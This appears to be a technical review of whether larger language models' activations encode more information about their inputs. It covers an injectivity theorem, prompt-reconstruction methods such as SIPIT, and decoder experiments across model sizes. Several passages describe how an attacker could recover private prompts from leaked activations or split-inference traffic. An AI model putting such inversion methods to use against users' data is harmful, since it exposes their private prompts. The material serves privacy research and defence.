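# Whether larger language models encode more information about their inputs in intermediate activations

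## What it means for an activation to carry information about the input

A large language model predicts text piece by piece. It converts the text it receives into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them through a series of layers until the last layer predicts what comes next. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and they hold whatever information about the text the model has to work with. How much of the text someone could recover from them matters in practice, because an attacker who obtains a model's activations might reconstruct a private prompt, and because some engineers hope to reduce computation by replacing long passages with single vectors. A narrower question is whether the activations of larger models carry more information about the input than those of smaller models, less, or the same amount.

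The published results seem to contradict each other. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different activations to different prompts, so no information about the prompt is lost. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, concluded that such models retain "not very much" information about their input. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found that models with 7 and 32 billion parameters compress their input during training, while a model with 1 billion does so less successfully.

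Much of the conflict between these three papers comes from differences in what they measured, and the same model could fit all their findings. Nikolaou and colleagues asked whether two activations are ever identical. Badger asked how much text a trained network could recover from one vector with limited compute. Conklin and colleagues computed a coarse statistic that relates activations, averaged over all layers, to single words and short phrases.

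### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes these tokens. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for that vocabulary item. Every layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation at that layer and position. A 500-token text in a 32-layer model therefore produces 16,000 activations.

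Each layer has two main components: attention, which copies information between positions, and a small neural network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. In models that generate text, attention copies only from earlier positions to later ones. The activation at the tenth token can therefore depend only on the first ten tokens, and only the activation at the final position, called the last-token state, can reflect the entire text. Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information, apparently to free up space.

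Width is the number of components in an activation, and it ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Model size is usually measured by parameter count, the number of weights the model has learned. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) report in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that Meta's Llama models have a width of 2,048 at 1 billion parameters and 16,384 at 405 billion. Width grows only eightfold over that range while the parameter count grows about 400-fold, so a finding about wider vectors does not automatically apply to larger models.

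### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. Let X be the input, drawn from some source of texts in which the text x has probability p(x). The entropy of X is the average number of bits needed to specify which text occurred:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Now let Z be the activation that the model computes from X. Someone who knows the value z of the activation may still be unsure about the text, and the conditional entropy averages that remaining uncertainty over all the activations that can occur:

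$$H(X|Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\sum_x p(x|z)\log_2 p(x|z).$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that the activation removes:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z).$$

If a model receives one of four equally likely inputs, A, B, C or D, the entropy of the input is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. If the model assigns a different activation to each input, the activation identifies the input, so H(X|Z) is zero and the activation carries 2 bits. If A and B share one activation and C and D share another, knowing the activation still leaves two equally likely inputs, so H(X|Z) is 1 bit and the activation carries the other bit.

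Once inputs A and B have the same activation, everything the model computes from that activation alone will be the same for both. This is an instance of the data processing inequality: processing a signal can preserve or destroy information about its source but cannot add any. In a transformer, the activations at all positions of one layer, taken together, therefore hold at least as much information about the text as those of any later layer. A single position can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention can bring it in from other positions. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of activations in a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, and at a fixed position the estimate rises with depth, as one would expect.

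Nobody can compute H(X|Z) directly for real text, because that would require the true probability of every text given every activation. Instead, researchers usually train a separate model, called a decoder, to recover the input from the activation. The decoder's average cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on H(X|Z).

### Choices that fix the question

Entropy is a property of the source of texts, not the model, so the same activations can carry very different amounts of information depending on how often each input occurs. If A makes up 97% of the inputs in the example above and the other three 1% each, H(X) drops to about 0.24 bits, and an activation that separates all four perfectly carries 0.24 bits instead of 2. In a related effect, the share of tokens that can be recovered from activations varies with the kind of text. When Badger trained decoders on the activations of BERT large, an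 older Google model, they recovered 40.2% of tokens from 16-token passages of general web text and 72.3% from mathematical web pages of the same length. With 512 tokens, the figures fell to 5.96% and 9.6%.

X need not be the whole text. Conklin and colleagues let X stand for the current token, or for that token with the one or two before it, because longer contexts recur too rarely for their statistical analysis. An activation that keeps the gist of a paragraph but little about the exact word at its own position would score low on the single-token version of the measure, though it could still carry plenty of information about the text as a whole.

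It also matters whether a study uses activations from one position or all of them. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to the last-token state alone, but their method for reconstructing a prompt needs the activations at every position of a layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary items at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last-token state alone to future work. Badger's decoders have a harder task than this method because they use a single vector for the entire passage.

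How much information an activation carries also depends on how precisely it is read. Suppose the activations for A and B differ only in the ninth decimal place. At full precision, the activation still separates all four inputs and carries 2 bits. If its components are rounded to six places, so that A and B merge while C and D stay distinct, it carries 1.5 bits. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) explicitly ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. This simplification is sensible for their theory, but it assumes away much of what could differ between models. *Readout Representation* (2025) builds tolerance into its measure, which is how far an activation can be disturbed before the text recovered from it has an error rate of 30%. That distance grew with the number of dimensions in vision models but showed no clear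 relation to width in language models.

Researchers probably disagree most about which decoder to use. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest one available, because a weaker one only gives a looser estimate of the same mutual information. They also argue that if every activation is unique to its sentence, the activations of a model like BERT contain exactly as much information about, say, parts of speech as the raw sentence does, so measuring mutual information can't show what the model has achieved. They say the field needs a formal notion of how easily information can be extracted.

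Usable information is the information that a given class of decoders can extract from an activation. Suppose four inputs have the activations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the task is to tell whether the two components are equal. The activation determines the answer, but a linear classifier fails because no straight line separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. Adding a third component, the product of the first two, would let it succeed. This adds no information in the sense of the data processing inequality, but it does add usable information for linear classifiers.

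Studies restrict their decoders in different ways. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, define recoverability as the best accuracy that any function could achieve, but train a linear decoder. Badger counts a model as invertible in practice only if someone can find a working decoder within about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that when no two texts share the same activations, recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it.

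Limited decoders also make differences between layers hard to interpret. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers identify the input token from its activation best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Wang and colleagues, also using linear decoders, found that recoverability in Meta's OPT-2.7b rises at first and falls in the late layers. The two studies used different models and trained their decoders differently, so their results need not conflict, but neither result can be used as a measure of mutual information. In the token study, for instance, accuracy improves again after the middle layers. A token's identity enters the network only at its own position and never reaches earlier positions, so the improvement most likely means that the middle layers held the information in a form that a linear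 classifier could not use.

Comparisons across model sizes also require a choice between measuring the amount of information and measuring it as a share of the maximum possible. *The Information of Large Language Model Geometry* (Tan, Li and Huang, 2024) divides its entropy estimate by the maximum because models of different sizes usually differ in width. The share is a reasonable thing to measure, but it can fall while the amount rises. For example, if a larger model's activation vector has eight times the capacity of a smaller model's and uses half as large a share of it, the larger model's vector holds four times as many bits.

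### Room in the vector and knowledge in the weights

An activation may carry less information about the input than it could hold. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) calls the amount it carries information retention and the upper limit information capacity. Kuratov and colleagues point out that a vector of 2,048 16-bit components has 32,768 bits, enough in theory for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. A 512-token passage needs at most about 8,700 bits at that rate, so poor recovery of such a passage from a vector of this size cannot come from a lack of raw storage, though a model may have no reason, or no practical way, to use all of that storage. *L²M* (2025) similarly argues that the size of the state in which a model stores the past limits how much mutual information it can capture between the earlier and later parts of a long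 text.

A model's weights store what it learned in training, while its activations, with some simplification, store what it has taken from the current input. Only the information in the activations is at issue here, but it is easy to confuse with information in the weights because decoders have weights of their own. If an activation preserved only the opening line of a famous poem, a decoder that had learned the poem could supply the rest, and counting every recovered word would overstate how much of the poem the activation carried.

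Kuratov and colleagues ran into this directly. They kept a language model fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. Llama-3.1-8B managed 1,568 tokens of a novel this way but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The gap mostly reflects how well the model predicts English. When they measured instead how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, compared with the same model working without it, the two kinds of text came out close together, at roughly 4,900 and 4,500 bits. Counting tokens alone would have made the vector for the novel look about twice as rich. (These were vectors optimised for the purpose, not activations computed from a text, so they speak to capacity.)

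### Four answers about size

One view is that a model's size doesn't affect how much information its activations carry about the input, because distinct texts almost surely produce distinct activations in small and large models alike. The mutual information between the input and the activation then equals the entropy of the input.

On a more pessimistic view, model size also has little effect, because predicting the next token seldom requires the whole text, and practical decoders recover only a small part of a long passage from the last-token state, even when the model is many times larger.

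Conklin and colleagues take a third position, that larger models discard more detail about single tokens and use a greater share of their activations for context.

On the remaining view, larger models carry more information about their inputs, because their vectors are wider and, with some exceptions, larger models can reproduce a longer text from a single vector.

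## The view that nothing is lost at any size

The strongest argument that size makes no difference is a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. They proved that if a model meets certain conditions, then with probability one, no two different inputs produce the same last-token state. A map with this property is called injective, and two inputs that share an output are called a collision.

### The theorem and its conditions

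The model must be a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length, a width of at least 4, and at least one attention head in each layer. All its components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the proof depends on. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that no single value has a positive probability. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

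Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state for the prompt s in a model with weights θ, and let θ_T be the weights after T training steps. With probability one over the random starting weights,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of prompts within the length limit.

Probability one is slightly weaker than certainty. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5, but the probability of that is zero. Similarly, some weights do produce collisions. For example, if two vocabulary items have the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every activation unchanged. Random starting weights have zero probability of producing collisions, and the harder part of the proof shows that this remains true after training.

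Sutter and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that the activations at all positions together identify the prompt, but only for randomly initialised, untrained transformers. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this is a weaker property than identifying the prompt from the last-token state alone, because two prompts could have different activations at the tenth position but the same last-token state.

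### How the proof works

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, such as 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … for the exponential function. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic too, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Almost all of a transformer's operations are therefore analytic. Matrix multiplications are polynomials, attention divides exponentials by a positive sum, and normalisation divides by the square root of a variance plus a small positive constant. If the nonlinear function inside each MLP is also analytic, the last-token state is an analytic function of the weights.

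Analyticity matters because an analytic function that is zero throughout some region must be zero everywhere. The function x² − 1, for instance, is zero at only two points. An analytic function of several variables can be zero along a curve or a surface, but these have no volume. The function max(0, x) is zero for all negative x but not everywhere, so it isn't analytic.

For any two prompts s and s', the squared distance between their last-token states is

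$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the two collide. Since h is analytic, either the prompts collide for all possible weights or the weights that make them collide have zero volume. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the former.

Nikolaou and colleagues show how to choose weights that give any two different prompts different last-token states. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, they set all the weights in the layers to zero, so that no layer adds anything. The last-token state is then the sum of the last token's embedding and a vector for its position, and they choose these so that the sums differ. This doesn't work for prompts such as "the cat slept" and "the dog slept", which have the same length and the same last token. For these, they use one attention head to copy the difference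 to the last position. They set its weights so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ, and copies a component that is present for "cat" and absent for "dog". The remaining layers add nothing, so the final last-token states also differ.

Each pair of prompts therefore collides only for a set of weights with zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs, these sets together also have zero volume, so with probability one, no pair collides at random starting weights.

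Training could in principle undo this. Take a model with one weight θ and a loss of θ²/2. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would send every starting value to exactly zero in one step, and zero might happen to be a setting with collisions. The proof has to exclude this sort of collapse. A training step with step size η replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, and the determinant of this map's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The determinant is also analytic, so one non-zero value is enough to show that it vanishes only on a set of zero volume. When all weights are zero, it equals

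$$(1 - \eta^2\|w\|^2)^d,$$

where d is the width and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so a step size below 1 makes the determinant positive. It follows that a training step cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any. The weights still have a density afterwards, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

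### Which models the theorem covers

Nikolaou and colleagues name GELU and tanh as examples of suitable nonlinear functions for the MLP, and they report that all those in modern language models qualify. ReLU, an older function defined as max(0, x), does not. Meta's OPT models, which Wang and colleagues used in their study of recoverability, use ReLU, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They may still have no collisions, because an MLP adds its result to the residual stream, where a detail that ReLU sets to zero inside the MLP can survive.

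The training condition is more restrictive. It allows gradient descent on single examples, on batches chosen in any way, or on the full dataset. But most developers of large models use Adam or a close variant, which scales the step for each weight using a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. That estimate involves a square root that is not analytic at zero, so the proof doesn't directly apply. It would be surprising if Adam moved billions of weights onto a set of zero volume, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

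The proof also assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares but not the vectors that it averages. If a prompt consists of a single repeated token with nothing before it, all positions therefore start with the same vector, and attention can only average identical vectors. One copy and two copies of the token then have exactly the same last-token state, whatever the weights. A start marker before the prompt, which Llama models use by default, generally removes this collision, because the share of attention that goes to the marker changes with the number of copies. Such prompts are far too rare to affect an average over real text, but the theorem needs some adjustment before it applies to most current models.

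### What follows for model size

If each prompt has its own last-token state, no uncertainty about the prompt remains, so

$$H(X|Z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z) = H(X).$$

The entropy H(X) depends only on the source of the texts, so a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 33 million carry the same amount of information about their input. The argument also applies to earlier layers, because cutting the network off after any of them leaves a smaller transformer that meets the same conditions. The last-token state therefore identifies the prompt from the first layer on. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the result from the last-token state to the model's next-token probabilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

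This is scale-invariance of a rather trivial kind. The theorem holds for a network of width 4 with one layer and random weights, which by this measure carries as much information about a long essay as any trained model does. Exact mutual information takes its maximum value for all of them, so it can't reveal any difference between small and large models, if there is one. (It also means that a decoder's loss on exact activations reflects only the decoder's own limitations.)

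### The search for collisions

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in models as people run them. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. For each model and layer, they compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion, counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision, and found none. The models included several sizes of GPT-2, Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories.

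They also tested two larger models, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, with weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounded weights can take only a few values, so they have no density and the theorem does not apply to them. No collisions appeared in these models either.

Two randomly chosen prompts usually have little in common, so most of the 5 billion comparisons were easy. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest to another prompt's, appended every vocabulary item to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. But two continuations of the same prompt differ in their last token, whose embedding goes straight into the last-token state. A pair of 1,000-token prompts that differ only in the third word would probably be harder to separate, because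 the difference reaches the last-token state only through attention, mixed with the contributions of hundreds of other tokens. A random sample of 100,000 prompts probably contains few such pairs.

The smallest distance found in each model can't be used to rank the models by how much information they preserve. In the final layer, it was 2.793 for TinyStories-33M, 8.759 for Phi-4 and 3.975 for Llama-3.1-70B, but this doesn't mean that Phi-4 preserves more than the much larger Llama model. Multiplying all of a model's activations by ten would multiply the distances by ten without adding any information, and different models' activations have no common scale. The distances also depend on width. If the components have a similar typical size, the distance between two unrelated vectors grows with the square root of the width, so vectors eight times as wide are nearly three times as far apart.

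The same caution applies to comparing layers within a single model. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between activations for different prompts typically increase with depth. This could mean that later layers separate prompts better, or only that their activations are larger.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The smallest final-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.620 in one table and 1.274 in another, and the first table lists 1.274 for Mistral-7B instead. The entries for Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini also differ between the tables. Nikolaou and colleagues write that rounding the weights more than doubles the smallest distance, but for Mistral-7B at 4 bits the increase is 54% by one table and 37% by the other. All these values are far above 10⁻⁶, so the finding of no collisions holds whichever are correct, but they are a poor basis for finer comparisons.

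### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Knowing that each prompt has its own activation would be of little practical use if finding the prompt required trying every possible one. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. SIPIT, the recovery method of Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the activations at all positions of a layer to recover the prompt from left to right.

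Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "c a b". SIPIT uses the model and the activation at each of the three positions to recover the prompt. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that "c" reproduces it. The second activation depends on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SIPIT tests "c a", "c b" and "c c" and finds that "c a" matches. Repeating this at the third position gives "c a b". This takes at most nine trials, compared with 27 for testing every three-token prompt. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the worst case is T × V trials instead of V to the power T. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, T × V is about a million.

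In practice, SIPIT needs to test far fewer candidates. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a freely variable vector, adjusts that vector to bring the model's activation closer to the observed one, and tries the vocabulary items nearest to it first.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random sequences. It recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the vocabulary in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes. An existing method that searches for approximate prompts recovered none of them. SIPIT also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts in 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Llama-3.1-8B took roughly five times as long as Mistral-7B, but its vocabulary is four times as large, so the time difference probably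 has little to do with how much information the activations contain. Because recovery was perfect in all three models, the experiment could not detect whether larger models' activations contain more information.

SIPIT also uses much less information from each activation than the theorem guarantees is there. When it reaches the twentieth position, it already has the first 19 tokens, so the twentieth activation only has to identify one of 50,257 candidates, which takes less than 16 bits. SIPIT would work even on the embeddings, before any layer has run. The last embedding contains nothing about the earlier tokens, but SIPIT can recover each of them from its own vector. Perfect recovery by SIPIT is therefore no evidence that anyone could read the whole text from the last-token state. Nikolaou and colleagues say only that this is possible in principle.

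Needing the activations at every position is less of an obstacle for an attacker. When a phone runs the first few layers of a model and a server runs the rest, the phone normally sends the activations for the entire prompt. A leaked cache could also cover all positions. The result is therefore serious for privacy even if the prompt can't be recovered from a single vector.

### When recovery fails although the information is there

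*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a similar attack that often fails. It also works through the prompt from left to right, using the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Small at all positions. But it adjusts the free vector for hundreds of steps before testing any real token, then checks the vocabulary items closest to the final vector.

With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, this method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token web prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. A faster setting, with 600 steps and 100 candidates, recovered 35% of prompts from web text and 10% from Wikipedia. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods. It took 0.65 seconds per token, while the other method took 17.8 seconds with the 1,000-step setting and 30.6 with the 2,000-step setting.

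The activations were the same in all these runs, so the gap between 35% and 100% comes from the search. Most errors were on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, while the method recovered content words almost perfectly. Errors were also detectable, because a correct token reproduces the observed activation to within rounding error and a wrong one does not. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones, which would not happen if the correct and wrong tokens produced the same activation.

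This is good evidence for GPT-2 Small on ten-token prompts, with an activation for each token. A decoder that fails to recover a long passage from a single vector may fail for the same reason, or because rounding erases small differences between vectors, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Finite precision and noise

On a real computer, an activation can take only finitely many values. If there are more possible prompts than values, some prompts must collide, meaning they produce the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can create collisions. Their practical claim therefore depends on their tests, which used rounded numbers. Most possible token sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever write, so a few collisions among them would barely change H(X|Z) for ordinary text.

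Noise is a more serious problem because it also affects ordinary prompts. An attacker might see only a compressed copy of the activations, or a company might add noise to protect its users. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error at each position is shorter than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens there. For example, if the two closest activations are 2 apart, an error of length 0.9 still leaves the observed activation nearest to the correct one. But the theorem guarantees only that the smallest distance is greater than zero, so it could be 1 or 10⁻⁹.

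The guarantee is also pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at the wrong candidate. Random noise rarely points that way. If noise of length L is spread evenly over d components, only about L/√d of it lies along any one direction. In GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, that is less than 4% of the noise's length. A wider vector can therefore withstand longer random noise if the distances between candidates stay the same. Whether they do in larger models is an empirical question.

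The equality between models of different sizes therefore holds only for exact activations. With noise, the mutual information depends on how far apart the activations of different prompts are relative to the noise, and the theorem does not guarantee that this ratio is the same across models.

*Readout Representation* measured tolerance to noise directly. For 64 web texts, it added random noise at ten levels to activations from layers at several depths, then searched for a text whose activations matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, recovery remained nearly perfect even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations had dropped to 0.3. At that level, independent noise has about ten times the variance of the original signal. In GPT-2, recovery was well above chance but never accurate, and some other OPT models also did worse than OPT-350m.

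The two models that tolerated noise best are outside the theorem's scope, BERT because its attention runs in both directions and OPT-350m because it uses ReLU. GPT-2, whose architecture fits the theorem closely, did much worse. So a model can tolerate a great deal of noise without meeting the theorem's conditions, and meeting them doesn't seem to make a model very tolerant. GPT-2's poor result may be partly due to the search, which adjusts the whole text at once instead of confirming each token before moving on to the next, as SIPIT does. These language models showed no clear relation between width and tolerance, but this is hard to interpret because they also differed in other ways.

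### Distinctions too small to use

Even without noise, a state that identifies a prompt may be useless for finding out what the prompt was about. A cryptographic hash, for example, turns a file into a short string that, in practice, no other file shares. Someone who has the file can confirm that the string belongs to it, but nobody can read the file's contents from the string. The theorem shows that a last-token state identifies its prompt at least as well as a hash identifies a file, but does not show that the state is any easier to read.

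Nikolaou and colleagues reply that when a probe (a simple decoder trained to detect one property of the text) fails, the cause cannot be missing information. This is correct for exact activations, and it is a useful warning against treating a failed probe as proof that a model has lost information. But it concerns the total information in the state, and people comparing models usually care about the information a decoder can use, whether that decoder is a separate network or the model's own later layers. Like any other decoder, those layers have fixed weights and compute with rounded numbers. If changing an early word shifts the last-token state only slightly, in a direction to which those layers barely respond, the model's next prediction will be practically the same with either word.

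## The view that little of the input can be recovered at any size

Training does little to keep an early word readable in the last-token state if changing that word barely affects the model's next prediction. Badger concludes from this that the last-token states of language models hold relatively little of the input, however much data and computing power went into training them.

### Why next-token training may not preserve the text

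Predicting a single token usually takes only a few of the earlier ones. For example, to choose between "lock" and "drawer" after three paragraphs about a lighthouse and the words "she put the key in the", a model needs some information about the setting but not the exact wording of the first paragraph. Although nobody can tell in advance which earlier words will matter later, a transformer doesn't have to pack them all into one vector, because attention can return to the earlier positions at any time. The last layer is an extreme case because later positions don't attend to its output, so training shapes that output only through the prediction of the next token.

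Badger adds that a function from a long text to one token maps many inputs to the same output, and that such a function doesn't guarantee that the intermediate vectors preserve the input. But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of loss. Badger accepts that distinct texts almost certainly get distinct vectors in any realistic collection of texts, and writes that all language models are invertible in this sense.

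He doubts that anyone can find the inverse. He admits that his limit for finding it, about 24 hours on an H100 or 96 on the older V100, is a matter of judgement. The limit also puts larger models at a disadvantage, because they take longer to run and so a decoder can be trained on fewer passages in the same time. A large model could fail where a small one passes even if their vectors are equally easy to read.

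### From a search to a trained decoder

In the earlier *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Badger (2024) searched directly for the hidden input text. He started from random input vectors, adjusted them for 500 steps to bring the model's last-layer activations closer to those of the text, and converted the result to tokens. For small transformers this recovered little or nothing, even when he used the activations at every position. He also cited similar failures beyond the first few layers of Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and proposed that attention loses most of the input.

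That inference now looks doubtful. SIPIT recovered nearly all of the short prompts it was tested on from a transformer's activations at all positions, and so did the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* at its slowest setting.

Badger's 2026 experiment replaces the search with a trained decoder. He freezes the language model's weights and removes the part that turns activations into predictions. He then runs a passage through the model and keeps only one vector, the last layer's state at the last token. A trained projection "unrolls" this vector into a separate input for each token position, and the decoder, usually of the same size and architecture as the model, predicts all the passage's tokens in one pass.

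In the unrolling that Badger and Neligeorge (2025) describe in *Know Your Limits*, each position receives a different window of the vector. Each window starts one component after the previous one and wraps around at the end of the vector, and the same learned matrix transforms every window. With a vector (a, b, c, d) and windows of two components, the four positions would receive (a, b), (b, c), (c, d) and (d, a).

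Badger and Neligeorge trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress a text into a vector and reconstruct the text from it. Transformer autoencoders learned poorly when the decoder received an identical copy of the vector at every position, but far better with unrolling. In 2024, Badger had found transformers much worse at this task than his alternative architecture, but much of that weakness came from his use of repeated copies.

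Badger scores the decoder in two ways. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that it places correctly. The entropy ratio compares its cross-entropy loss with the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

$$H_r = 1 - \frac{\text{decoder's loss}}{\text{loss of a uniform guess}}.$$

The ratio is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a uniform guess. Badger's small models use a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, for which a uniform guess has a loss of 9.03 nats per token, so a decoder with a loss of 6.214 has a ratio of 0.31. A decoder that ignores the vector and has only learned which tokens are common also scores well above zero, so a ratio of 0.31 doesn't mean that the vector holds 31% of the text.

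### Results at 512 tokens

Badger trained small models on educational web pages and tested how well decoders could reconstruct unseen 512-token passages. The decoder recovered 4.67% of tokens from an untrained transformer and 5.01% from a transformer trained to predict the next token, a difference of fewer than two tokens per passage.

He ran the same test on masked mixers, which replace attention with learned weights that depend only on token position. Accuracy rose from 4.67% without training to 5.48% after next-token training. The untrained transformer also scored 4.67%, most likely because both decoders predicted the most common token at every position.

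The transformer's results look slightly less poor when measured by loss. Next-token training lowered the loss by 0.43 nats per token, or roughly 300 bits over the whole passage. A vector could convey that much information by indicating the topic and likely vocabulary, without identifying many individual words.

As a control, Badger trained autoencoders of the same kinds, froze the encoders, which produce the vectors, and trained new decoders on them. The new decoders recovered 33.5% of tokens from the transformer's vectors and 76.96% from the mixer's. The decoders trained together with the encoders recovered 43.3% and 91.84%. With 256 tokens instead of 512, these jointly trained decoders recovered 95.4% and 99.6%. The mixers' vectors had 1,024 components and the transformers' had 512, which may explain part of the gap between the two architectures.

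Transformers of similar design scored about 5% and 33.5%, which suggests that the difference comes from the training objective. Another result supports this. Badger took a mixer autoencoder and trained it further for retrieval, which teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors. Its accuracy was then 5.46%, about the same as for a mixer that had never learned to reconstruct text.

He tests his argument more directly with what he calls memory models. An encoder turns each chunk of a text into one vector, and a decoder reads these vectors in place of the earlier tokens. The decoder cannot attend to the original words, so it can get information about them only from the vectors. Next-token training alone did not produce vectors that helped with copying. When the task was to repeat an earlier part of the text, the model got 43.65% of tokens right, hardly more than its 43.15% on ordinary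 next-token prediction. After Badger added copying to the training objective, copying accuracy rose to 86.1%, while next-token accuracy fell only to 42.07%. The architecture can evidently store far more in a readable form than next-token training leads it to store, with little loss of next-token accuracy.

### What the autoencoder control cannot settle

Even these narrower vectors have enough raw capacity to hold a 512-token passage. Badger and Neligeorge report a next-token loss of about 2.6 nats for a small model. At that loss, the model's predictions can be used to compress the passage to about 1,900 bits, or fewer than four bits for each of a vector's 512 components.

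The control shows that a new decoder can learn to read a frozen encoder's vectors, with a loss of 10 to 15 percentage points. But that encoder had been trained together with a similar decoder, which pushed it towards vectors that such a decoder can read. Next-token training doesn't push a language model's vectors in that direction, so they might hold the text in a form that the new decoder can't learn to read in the time allowed.

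The untrained transformer shows how wide this gap can be. In exact arithmetic, its last-token state almost surely identifies the passage, yet the decoder did no better than guessing a common token. In a typical untrained transformer, attention spreads almost evenly over the text, so each of 512 words contributes about 1/500 of an average, and word order leaves only faint traces. Rounding may have erased some of those traces, and the decoder may have failed to use the rest. Both explanations may also apply to the 5.01% figure after next-token training.

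Badger's own experiments showed that a decoder can leave available information unused. He trained a decoder to copy text from vectors that held nearly all of it, produced by a frozen autoencoder, but at first the vectors didn't help. He suspected that the decoder had learned to predict each token from the preceding ones and ignore the vectors. Copying improved once he trained the decoder on the vectors alone before giving it the tokens as well. When he did the same with vectors from an encoder trained for next-token prediction, the decoder still learned little from them. The training order therefore doesn't fully explain the failure on language models, but a better decoder could still change the result.

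### Larger models and shorter passages

To test whether scale helps, Badger trained decoders on three already trained models. BERT large has about five times as many parameters as his small transformers, Alibaba's Qwen 3 0.6b has nine times as many, and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters has 14 times as many. The Qwen and Llama models also received more than 1,000 times the training compute. (The paper's tables label the Llama model 3.1, but Meta's 1-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.2, the name the paper uses elsewhere.) The table gives token accuracy, with the entropy ratio in brackets.

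| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, web text | 40.2% (0.719) | 11.6% (0.481) | 6.6% (0.406) | 5.96% (0.376) |
| Qwen 3 0.6b, web text | 35.7% (0.614) | 12.7% (0.459) | 6.62% (0.414) | 5.61% (0.402) |
| Llama 1b, web text | 34.8% (0.665) | 11.2% (0.490) | 6.0% (0.434) | 5.30% (0.419) |
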